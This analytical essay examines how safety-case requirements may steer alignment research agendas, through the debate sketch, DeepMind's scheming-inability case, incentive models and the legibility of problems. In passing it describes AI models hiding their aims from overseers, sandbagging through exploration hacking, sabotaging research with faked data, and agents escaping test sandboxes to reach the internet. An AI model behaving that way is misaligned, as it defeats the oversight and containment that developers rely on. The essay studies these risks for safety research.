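# Risks of letting safety-case requirements steer the alignment research agenda

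## What a safety case is and how it came to direct alignment research

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, typically to persuade a regulator or an internal review board before a system goes into service. In the past few years, researchers have applied the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of them also write the argument before the system exists and treat the points where it fails as research problems. Many of these problems fall within alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend.

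Supporters of this way of working expect it to coordinate a scattered field. Critics worry that research will drift towards whatever fits into a reviewable argument, while dangers that fit badly get little attention. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how safety cases work and who asks for them.

### The parts of a safety case

The standard definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which described a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The ministry also required the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. The first two requirements concern its effect on a reader, and the third concerns its reasoning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites the ministry's 2007 text and uses a shorter version of the definition.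 *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of the AI safety-case literature, uses the phrase "acceptably safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" in a similar sense, to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case does not have to show that the risk is zero, and its conclusion holds only for the setting it describes. For example, a model that is safe enough in an offline data centre may not be safe enough with an internet connection.

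A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be "this agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this deployment". The writer splits it into smaller claims, or replaces it with one that is easier to support, and repeats this until each branch ends in evidence, such as test results, a proof, a survey of experts or an analysis of how an attack might go. The arguments are the reasons why the lower items are enough to support the one above. For example, a writer who splits "the agent cannot do serious damage" into three kinds of damage must give a reason to think there is no fourth. The notation also includes defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim if they were true.

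A safety-case sketch outlines a safety case for a system or method that does not yet exist and marks the missing parts. These parts, called holes, are claims that nobody can yet support, so each becomes a research problem.

The holes in a safety case depend on the kind of argument it uses. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm. A control argument is that measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop the system even if it tried. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will not cause the harm, even if it could do so despite such measures. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves earned credibility, and is meant for systems so powerful that human assessment is no longer enough.

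Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move along this sequence as capabilities grow, and the published sketches have followed the same order. According to Buhl and colleagues, by May 2025 researchers had sketched inability and control arguments and had touched on trustworthiness in work on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Buhl and colleagues' paper was the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, which they call an alignment safety case. Inability arguments create demand for research on capability tests, and control arguments create demand for research on monitoring and attempts to break containment. Only trustworthiness arguments depend on knowing what a model is trying to do.

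### From sketch to research agenda

The clearest example of using a sketch to plan research comes from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research. The team explained its method in a May 2025 post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*, which starts from a coordination problem. The value of one group's work depends on what other groups are doing, because a theoretical training protocol is of little use without an efficient implementation, and an implementation is of little use without data showing that the theory applies to real models. The team wrote that these dependencies are hard to see, so researchers concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others that matter more to the whole.

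AISI therefore offers safety cases as a remedy for much the same bias that critics expect them to cause. Its approach is to break alignment proposals into sketches with explicit gaps, then find people to fill them. The team hopes to state many of the gaps as self-contained problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, and to pay specialists who have never worked on alignment to solve them. It thinks existing problems alone could support a tenfold increase in the number of theorists in the area.

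Two early choices narrowed the agenda. The first sketches concern honesty, partly because many routes from misalignment to large-scale harm pass through deception, and partly because honesty is more tractable than other aspects of alignment, since researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes verify it. AISI claims only that honesty covers "a reasonable portion" of the risks. The team also favours what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process, given enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity), will produce a system with some specified property. Such a proof must be paired with evidence that the real training run got close enough to the ideal one. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's plans, Pfau (2025) placed this approach between tests alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a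 full proof that a given model always obeys its specification, which looks too hard.

### The debate sketch and its four claims

Debate is a proposed solution to scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback during training when the people judging it have limited skill and time. If a model writes a research plan that no human can properly assess, human approval is a poor training signal. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent.

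Buhl and colleagues apply this to a model slightly more capable than humans which does AI research inside the company that built it. The main part of the sketch concerns an agent in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours on what would take people a week or two, it returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, for example faked data or bugged code in the paper. To call the system safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

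1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. Formally, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. The game rewards correct answers, so that at any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate does not drift past a slightly larger bound, ε, once the system is in use.
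4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Nobody can check the answers directly, so the link between good play and correct answers has to be argued indirectly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, M, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. M would take far too much computing power to run, but they suppose that its outputs would be true. Debate provides evidence about what M would output, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about who would win from that position in general. This fails if a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in any practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues think a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, should make that a losing strategy. In it, one debater breaks its answer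 into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The protocol works only where small changes in those probabilities leave the result unchanged, and the sketch contains no evidence that real questions meet this condition. Human judges may also err systematically, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case.

Keeping the error rate steady during deployment is simpler, at least in theory. Debate continues to score the system's answers and actions, and developers retrain the system at short intervals. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining and T the total number of steps. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of ρk√T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. Debate gives an imperfect signal, which adds a term of order ρε′T,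 so the average loss is not guaranteed to fall below roughly ρε′.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the setting. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, as though a hostile system had chosen it, and use Z for the number of bad actions that effective sabotage would take. As an illustration, an agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets and errs once per thousand will commit about ten bad actions on average, so the argument works only if Z is well above ten. It fails in high-stakes settings, where one or two errors would be enough. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous systems will probably be in such settings, and that nobody can make a strong argument with current techniques even for the low-stakes case.

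### Following one claim down to a fundable problem

Buhl and colleagues' argument that training has taught the system to play well requires three things. First, a pair of debaters that plays near-optimally must exist within realistic computing limits, which a proof could establish. Second, training must have converged, which a flattening of returns would indicate. Third, it must have converged close to the best play available, rather than at a point where small adjustments have merely stopped helping.

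Most of the trouble is in that last requirement. They have weak evidence, from much simpler games, that ordinary training can find good play in reasonable time. They also assume that the main risk is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument and never use it. They admit that this assumption is "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank. Ruling out exploration hacking would require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward, and nobody knows how to get one.

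The research agenda starts from this gap in the argument. Buhl and colleagues and the AISI team list several ways to address it. Researchers could deliberately train models to hack exploration, then test remedies on them. They could let a trusted model attempt a task many times, keep the best attempt, and use the gain to estimate how much reward further exploration should yield. Or they could freeze one debater and train the other harder against it. If the frozen debater's reward holds up, it was probably not holding anything back.

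Another line of research treats the problem as one of eliciting bad contexts, which means taking a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs and finding nearby inputs on which it would behave badly. In his talk Pfau said that doing this efficiently seems to require tools for examining the model's internals. One candidate is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that does not need the convexity assumptions that neural networks violate. AISI's list of open problems includes the question of whether this theory could be used to identify what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. A mathematician could work on that question without an opinion about debate, while a group working on debate could continue by assuming the question is solved.

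Pfau ended by inviting applications for funding. AISI was running a request for proposals and planned to fund as many attempts on each subproblem as possible, whether theory, datasets, evaluations or training methods.

It is less clear how much the sketch itself contributed. UK AISI says that the problems "are not novel to the safety case sketch", and that the sketch adds a precise statement of what needs solving and which assumptions are available. One reader who did not expect debate to work commented under the post that the subproblems would still be broadly useful. The person who replied for the team said that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the problem than before, which was encouraging because it might be tractable. This is direct testimony that writing a sketch changed someone's priorities, but it comes from one person and does not show whether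 the new priority was better. Pfau's hope that a different oversight method would lead to the same subproblems is also untested, since the agenda rests on a single detailed sketch.

### Three channels of steering

Safety cases can influence what researchers do in three ways, which differ in how much force they carry.

A law or company policy can require a safety argument before a developer trains or deploys a model. The developer then assigns staff to produce the evidence the argument needs. According to Buhl and colleagues, several companies had made such commitments by May 2025 for future models that cross capability thresholds. Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI to similar documents. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, records one such requirement in a passage on misalignment. It calls for an "affirmative case"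 that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

A funder can pay for research that fills gaps in safety cases. AISI does this, and it doesn't need the power to block a model to do so. A researcher who dislikes the agenda can decline the grant, but a specialist from outside the field, with no independent view of which alignment problems matter, is likely to accept the funder's list.

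Researchers can also choose topics because they expect someone to want the results in a safety case later. This third channel needs no rule or grant, and it is the hardest to document because private expectations leave no policy text or call for proposals.

### What anyone actually requires in December 2026

Company policy has moved furthest at OpenAI. At the end of September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines call for developers to prepare structured safety documentation before a frontier training run. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review it, and each should be able to veto the run. The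 Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the list of guidelines but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

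Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI used firmer language in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The post says that the company has "introduced new processes such as safety cases", that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. It also says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on sandboxing and monitoring while a model is in training. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is largely a control argument. To the extent that OpenAI's reviews shape its research, the most immediate need is probably for better containment and for ways to measure how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour. Alignment evidence would probably matter more as models receive wider access.

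Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to produce a safety case. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it agree to submit a report on each covered model explaining why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail, which is a good part of what a safety case contains. But signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

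No binding rule in California, New York or the European Union requires a safety case. OpenAI's practice fits that reading. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how it meets the Californian and European requirements. When announcing it, the company said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. In October, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that US federal policy still rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders.

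That could change, as several current proposals would bring the law closer to requiring a safety case. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require tests, safety plans, public reports and regular outside review, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and suggested mandatory risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It proposes that the test at the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe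 behaviour. Even if no legislature adopts that proposal, it already gives scientists a reason to choose monitorability when they decide what to work on next year.

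## Ranking research by the safety arguments it would support

The safety-case fit of a line of research is how directly it would supply a claim, method or piece of evidence that a safety case needs. A scientist ranks research by this fit when they choose to work on monitorability because a regulator may one day require evidence of it. A funder does the same when they pay people to fill the gaps in a safety-case sketch.

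Fit depends on the particular argument. The same technique can supply a missing step in one sketch and be irrelevant to another, and it can gain fit when someone publishes a new sketch. A result contributes more directly when less work is needed to use it in the argument. An exploration guarantee would directly support the debate sketch's claim that training has taught the debaters to play well. A theorem in singular learning theory would contribute less directly, because someone would have to turn it into a method for finding bad contexts and then show that the method works on real models.

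### What fit leaves out

Fit concerns only how well a research result supports a claim in a safety case. For the research to reduce risk through that case, the case must also change what a developer or regulator does, and that change must prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. Fit is therefore different from expected risk reduction, which is the expected harm if nobody does the research minus the expected harm if somebody does.

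A theory of impact, also called a theory of change, is a causal account of how research would do some good. Research could do good by contributing to a safety case, but also in many other ways. Companies might adopt a training technique because it is cheap, without documenting why it makes their models safer, or an experiment might persuade legislators that a danger is real.

Quality of evidence is how strongly a result supports the claim it was meant to support. A researcher can judge fit before running an experiment, but quality of evidence only afterwards.

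In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the argument, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. DeepMind tested for both with proxy tasks. The tests fit the safety case almost perfectly, because DeepMind used them directly as evidence for its argument.

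In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered whether each set of results would be more likely if the relevant claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks those abilities in the form that matters in deployment.

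The tests probably fit the safety case well but did little to reduce risk, though nobody has measured their effect on risk. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini or was only exploratory research. They also pointed out that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, make a product more useful, so the developer is working to build capabilities that would invalidate the argument. DeepMind released its tests openly, and they could still give early warning about a later model.

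The same safety case also provides an example of the reverse. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. As AI systems write more of the world's software, research that made them less likely to produce such an update by mistake could prevent a great deal of harm. That research would have almost no fit with DeepMind's argument, which concerns harm from a model covertly pursuing its own aims, because evidence about honest errors would not support it. The same research would have high fit with a safety case that covered accidents.

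### The argument that fit corrects a bias

Nobody claims that fit and risk reduction are the same thing. The case for using fit is that researchers already choose their problems badly, and that a sketch would help them choose better. It combines UK AISI's account of its method with a more general claim about what safety cases are good for, and it runs as follows:

1. Alignment problems depend on one another, so the value of one result depends on what other people produce.
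2. Without a shared frame, researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable.
3. Writing a safety-case sketch exposes the parts they have neglected.
4. Ranking research by fit therefore moves effort from crowded problems to neglected ones.

UK AISI justifies using sketches by pointing to dependencies between problems, yet it describes most of the questions from its debate sketch as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that people can work on each without waiting for progress on the others. These statements are compatible because the value of solving one problem can still depend on solving the others. A team can study exploration hacking on its own, but solving it will not make debate safe if human judges are systematically wrong.

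This kind of dependence is a good reason to map the problems, but a weaker reason to rank them by fit. All four claims in the debate sketch must hold, so research on any of them has high fit. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 90% chance of establishing each of the first three claims and a 10% chance of establishing the fourth, and that these chances are independent. The argument then has a 7.3% chance of succeeding. Making one of the first three claims certain would raise that to 8.1%, whereas raising the fourth from 10% to 20% would double it to 14.6%. To choose between these projects, a funder needs to know which claims are weakest as well as which projects fit the argument, and a good sketch can help show this.

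**Do researchers drift?** UK AISI says they do, but gives no count of who works on what. The claim is plausible, since a problem that yields a neat theorem or a quick experiment is easier to build a career on. But to be confident of correcting the drift, a funder would still need to know how large it is and which problems are neglected because of it.

There is also some reason to think that the preference for tractable problems persists even when a safety-case sketch guides the research. Tractability was one of UK AISI's reasons for starting with honesty, and UK AISI also considers feasibility when it awards grants. In the first round of the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025, it received more than 800 applications and assessed them for feasibility, relevance, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their theory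 of change, and announced 60 grants after expert review. UK AISI puts the total at over £27 million.

Funders have good reason to ask about feasibility, because money spent on a hopeless problem does no good. But tractability then influences the choice twice, when the funder decides what to sketch and when it decides which gaps to fund work on. The criteria also show that even the clearest supporter of safety-case research does not choose projects only by how well they fit a safety case. Fit may well count towards relevance, but it is not a listed criterion, and the grants cover fields as varied as mathematics, learning theory and economics. UK AISI also says that its interests extend beyond safety cases, for example to how models behave over long tasks and how coding agents exploit flaws in their reward signals.

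There is more evidence on whether writing a sketch exposes what people neglect, though most of it is testimony. *Safety cases for frontier AI* draws on experience in other industries to argue that an explicit argument helps people spot flaws in reasoning, see what follows when a piece of evidence changes, and pinpoint where they disagree. It also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. The nature of the risks makes such evidence hard to obtain, but most practitioners believe in the method.

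In January 2026, the organiser of a small email survey published the results of asking researchers who work on AI safety cases whether such cases are feasible and useful. The results include only two replies, one from Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 work that distinguished the four kinds of argument, and one from an anonymous expert. The organiser took the other opinions from published writing, including that of Ryan Greenblatt, a critic who worries about how arguing that a model is safe affects researchers. The survey therefore cannot show what safety-case researchers in general believe.

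Clymer expected most of the value to "come from improving the clarity of researchers' thinking", and gave an example. A model might have a fault too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. On some unusual occasion, one copy might reason its way into hostility towards humans and then pass that reasoning to every other copy. Neither behavioural tests nor inspection of the model's internals would easily rule this out. Clymer concluded that developers will need a varied population of models that do not all fail in the same way. He said he would not have been thinking about this if he had not been considering how to make a comprehensive safety case.

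This is a good example of a neglected problem coming to light, much like the UK AISI researcher coming to see exploration hacking as a larger part of the alignment problem. Both are first-hand reports from people who had already invested in the method. The anonymous expert was also positive, but when asked whether safety cases would do much for safety, answered only "Yes".

Clymer's view also gives less support to ranking research by fit than it might seem to. If the main benefit is clearer thinking, researchers can get it by writing a sketch, and can then choose their projects on other grounds. Clymer thought that ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company would be more useful than helping the company write safety cases. The survey's organiser similarly favoured technical work that would remain valuable even if safety cases never governed decisions.

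Other methods also find neglected problems. UK AISI notes that earlier experiments on debate uncovered the obfuscated arguments problem, which is now among the most important difficulties its sketch must address. The external review of DeepMind's case is a more revealing test because it examined a finished argument. Barrett and colleagues found the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own possible defeaters, which made it easier to criticise. For example, DeepMind had claimed that humans under its normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers could reply with the CrowdStrike outage, in which one bad update and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause such harm.

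The reviewers considered DeepMind's published analysis of the possible routes to harm incomplete, so they also worked out for themselves how a model deployed inside Google could cause severe harm. They found, for example, that staff might gradually rely too much on AI and let their checks weaken, which a later model could exploit. The whole review, which took six people about four person-months, suggests that an explicit argument makes its own weak claims easier to find, but that finding a missing route to harm requires a separate search.

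Few of the available arguments have had this kind of scrutiny. Feakins and colleagues list the main documents on alignment safety cases, including the debate sketch, and report that none of the work they cite has been formally peer reviewed. They think this is probably because the field works on short timescales. Peer review would not guarantee that a sketch is complete, but a funder who relies on an unreviewed sketch to correct a whole field's blind spots is trusting a few authors a great deal.

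Fit therefore corrects the bias only if the sketch covers enough of the danger. Simple arithmetic shows how much this condition matters.

### A model with three routes

A hypothetical system has three misalignment routes, causal paths by which it could pursue unintended aims and do serious harm. They carry risks of 4%, 3% and 3%, and for simplicity the total risk is their sum, 10%. Researchers have 6 units of effort to spend. Every 2 units spent on a route halve its risk, so x units reduce an initial risk r to r × 2^(−x/2). The available safety-case sketch covers only the first two routes.

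A funder who ranks strictly by fit spends nothing on the third route. The best split between the other two is about 3.4 and 2.6 units, which brings each down to about 1.22%. A funder who could see all three routes would spend about 2.55 units on the first and 1.72 on each of the others, which brings each down to about 1.65%. The table compares these two allocations with two less deliberate ways to spend the same effort.

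| How researchers spend the 6 units | Risk on covered routes | Risk on uncovered route | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first route | 3.50% | 3.00% | 6.50% |
| By fit, on covered routes only | 2.45% | 3.00% | 5.45% |
| Evenly across all three routes | 3.50% | 1.50% | 5.00% |
| Best possible split | 3.30% | 1.65% | 4.95% |

Suppose a reviewer sees only the safety case and approves a system if its risk on the covered routes is below 2.5%. The reviewer would approve the system with a total risk of 5.45% and reject the one with a total risk of 4.95%, even though nobody has cheated and every number in the case is correct.

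A properly written safety case should not allow this, because its top claim covers the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives a sample requirement that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, by whatever route, stays below one in ten million. To meet it, a developer would have to argue that the list of routes was complete. In practice, the scope of a case can be less clear. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's top claim was very broad, although the company seems to have meant only harm from misalignment, and they could not tell whether it included a person misusing a model that was also scheming. A hurried reader could take a low risk estimate for the covered routes as an estimate of the total risk.

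The table also shows that the value of ranking by fit depends on what it replaces. If researchers would otherwise crowd onto the first route, ranking by fit cuts the total risk from 6.50% to 5.45%, which is the kind of correction UK AISI hopes for. If they would otherwise spread themselves evenly, it raises the total risk, since an even split comes within 0.05 percentage points of the best result without any planning. The missing data on drift therefore matter a great deal, because the case for ranking by fit gets stronger as the existing bias grows, even when the sketch is incomplete.

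Supporters can also reply, within the same model, that a route may be missing from the sketch because nobody knows how to make progress on it. So far the model has assumed that risk is equally easy to reduce on all three routes. If halving the risk on the third route takes 3 units instead of 2, the loss from ignoring it, compared with the best split, falls from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. At 4 units the loss is 0.03, and beyond about 4.9 units it disappears, because the best split then spends nothing on the third route either.

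The figure of 4.9 comes from comparing how much the next small amount of effort would reduce risk on each route. Under the fit-based allocation, each covered route has a risk of 1.22% that halves with every 2 units of effort, so its risk falls at a rate proportional to 1.22/2, or 0.61. The uncovered route has a risk of 3%, and if halving it takes h units, its risk starts to fall at a rate proportional to 3/h. The two rates are equal when h is about 4.9. If h is higher, effort always reduces risk more on the covered routes.

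This is a serious reply, and the situation it describes may be common in alignment research. But it depends on someone knowing how hard the uncovered route is. Leaving the route out does little harm for now if researchers have studied it and found no way to make progress. If they left it out because they never thought of it, or because it was awkward to express as a claim, they have no reason to expect it to be unusually hard. A reader cannot tell from the sketch alone which of these happened.

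The model also leaves out a reason to concentrate effort. It assumes that each unit of effort does some good straight away, but a safety case may be useless until it is finished. A developer might restrict an AI system's internet access until there is a complete argument for one particular use, in which case half an argument for each of three uses would not allow any of them. However, uncertainty favours spreading effort, because real funders do not know the starting risks to within a percentage point and may be badly wrong about which routes are largest.

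### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a more general version of this problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. The paper's main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which encourages them to work harder on the basic skills in the test but may also lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

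How large the bonus should be depends on how the two tasks interact. Let B₁ be the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills and B₂ the benefit of a little more on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Let C₁₂ be how much effort on one task raises the cost to the teacher of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ how quickly effort on higher-order thinking becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. The best bonus for test scores is then proportional to

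B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

When the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive, and the best bonus is smaller than the benefit of basic skills alone would suggest, and can even be negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be larger because rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one.

In alignment research, the measured task is work that fits a sketch, and the unmeasured task is work on routes that the sketch omits. The three-route model is an extreme case of competition between them, since each unit spent on a covered route is a unit less for the uncovered one. In reality, work on a covered route may also help the uncovered one. A method for detecting exploration hacking, developed for the debate sketch, might also make it easier to study a danger unrelated to debate. UK AISI's claim that its problems would be useful beyond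 debate amounts to saying that C₁₂ is small or negative. If this is right, rewarding fit does much less damage than the three-route model implies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to pay no bonus at all. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder whose timeliness is easy to measure but whose care is not, and the job is worthless if the builder takes no care. The best contract then pays a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide that work as the homeowner wishes. Many scientists would probably meet the first condition, since they choose research partly because they enjoy it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who can divide tasks between two workers does best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other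 the rest.

These theorems describe a simplified workplace, and the paper's supporting evidence comes from ordinary businesses, so neither shows how scientists respond to a research agenda. For example, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when they found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts weaker incentives and closer ties where measurement is poor, which fits this pattern.

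The model differs from research funding in two ways that matter here. The employer in the model knows that the unmeasured task exists and how much it is worth, but a funder working from a sketch may not know that a route is missing. A fixed salary would leave scientists free to pursue that route, but the funder could not ask them to. The model also has a fixed group of workers dividing their effort, while UK AISI is trying to bring new people into the field. A complexity theorist new to alignment takes no effort away from an uncovered route by starting on a covered one. The competition is more likely to be over money and the time of the few experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers and review their proposals.

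## Whether the criterion favours problems that decision-makers can already understand

Company leaders and board committees, and perhaps one day regulators, decide whether a safety case is good enough. If they do not recognise a problem, a developer can win approval without addressing it, and research on it will seem to add nothing to the case. The computer engineer Wei Dai described a general form of this worry in a November 2025 forum post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. The post does not mention safety cases, but it concerns the same choice between research problems.

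Dai calls a safety problem legible if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to deploy a system, or allow one to be deployed, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead without a solution. He acknowledges that legibility comes in degrees but uses two categories for simplicity. His examples of highly legible problems include a model helping terrorists build bioweapons or saying outright that it wants to cause human extinction. The post gives no example of an illegible problem because he expected most readers to dismiss any real example as not a problem at all. Five days later, after many requests, he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

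A problem's legibility to decision-makers is separate from its importance (how much harm it could do), its tractability (how much progress researchers can expect for their effort) and its measurability. Anyone can understand the danger of a model that secretly plans to harm people, but nobody has a dependable test for such planning. A scientist could measure how much the result of a prover-estimator debate changes when the probabilities shift slightly, but few ministers would see why a large change should stop a release.

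How easily people understand a problem also depends on the audience. Commenters under Dai's post discussed gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. Some readers find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once researchers solve alignment.

### Dai's argument and its link to safety cases

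Dai reasons as follows:

1. Leaders tend to hold back deployment while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They do not hold back for problems they cannot see.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. The illegible problems remain, and researchers have less time to solve them.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for reducing existential risk, much like work that makes AI more capable. He thinks the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, because leaders would then hold back for those too. He ranks this above trying to solve an illegible problem directly, since a developer is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem that nobody in charge has noticed.

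Dai made a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which tries to persuade the public that building superhuman AI is too dangerous. He thinks it focuses too much on misaligned AI taking control. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to wait, even though other dangers remained.

One can infer from Dai's argument, although he did not write this, that ranking research by fit will select legible problems if safety-case reviewers ask only about problems they recognise. He came close to saying this in a comment under his list, where he wrote that alignment work at AI companies will "almost by definition be work on legible problems". He would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different, or who are trying to make illegible problems clearer to their colleagues.

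The inference is stronger for some safety cases than for others. When company policy requires a safety case, senior staff and directors read it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group among the bodies that reviewed risks under 2025 policies. UK AISI's debate sketch did not have to satisfy such readers. Specialists wrote it, and its gaps include exploration hacking, which hardly any board member would have raised unprompted. A funder who ranks research by how well it fits that sketch favours problems specialists can understand, which is a much milder bias.

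### Whether leaders hold back

One commenter under Dai's post doubted its first premise, which they called the "halt assumption". About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to force a release even if researchers clearly showed a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. A third pointed to software companies' habit of releasing products early because they can fix them later.

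Dai replied that the argument still works if it is restricted to problems "actually likely to gate deployment". With that restriction the logic holds, but the conclusion is narrower. If only a handful of problems delay a release, most work on legible problems does not bring deployment forward, and the argument gives no reason to avoid that work.

OpenAI's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, supports the premise for some dangers. It requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

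Two decisions in September 2026 are better evidence than the policy. In the first, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and set teams of AI agents to test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that it also barred internet access.

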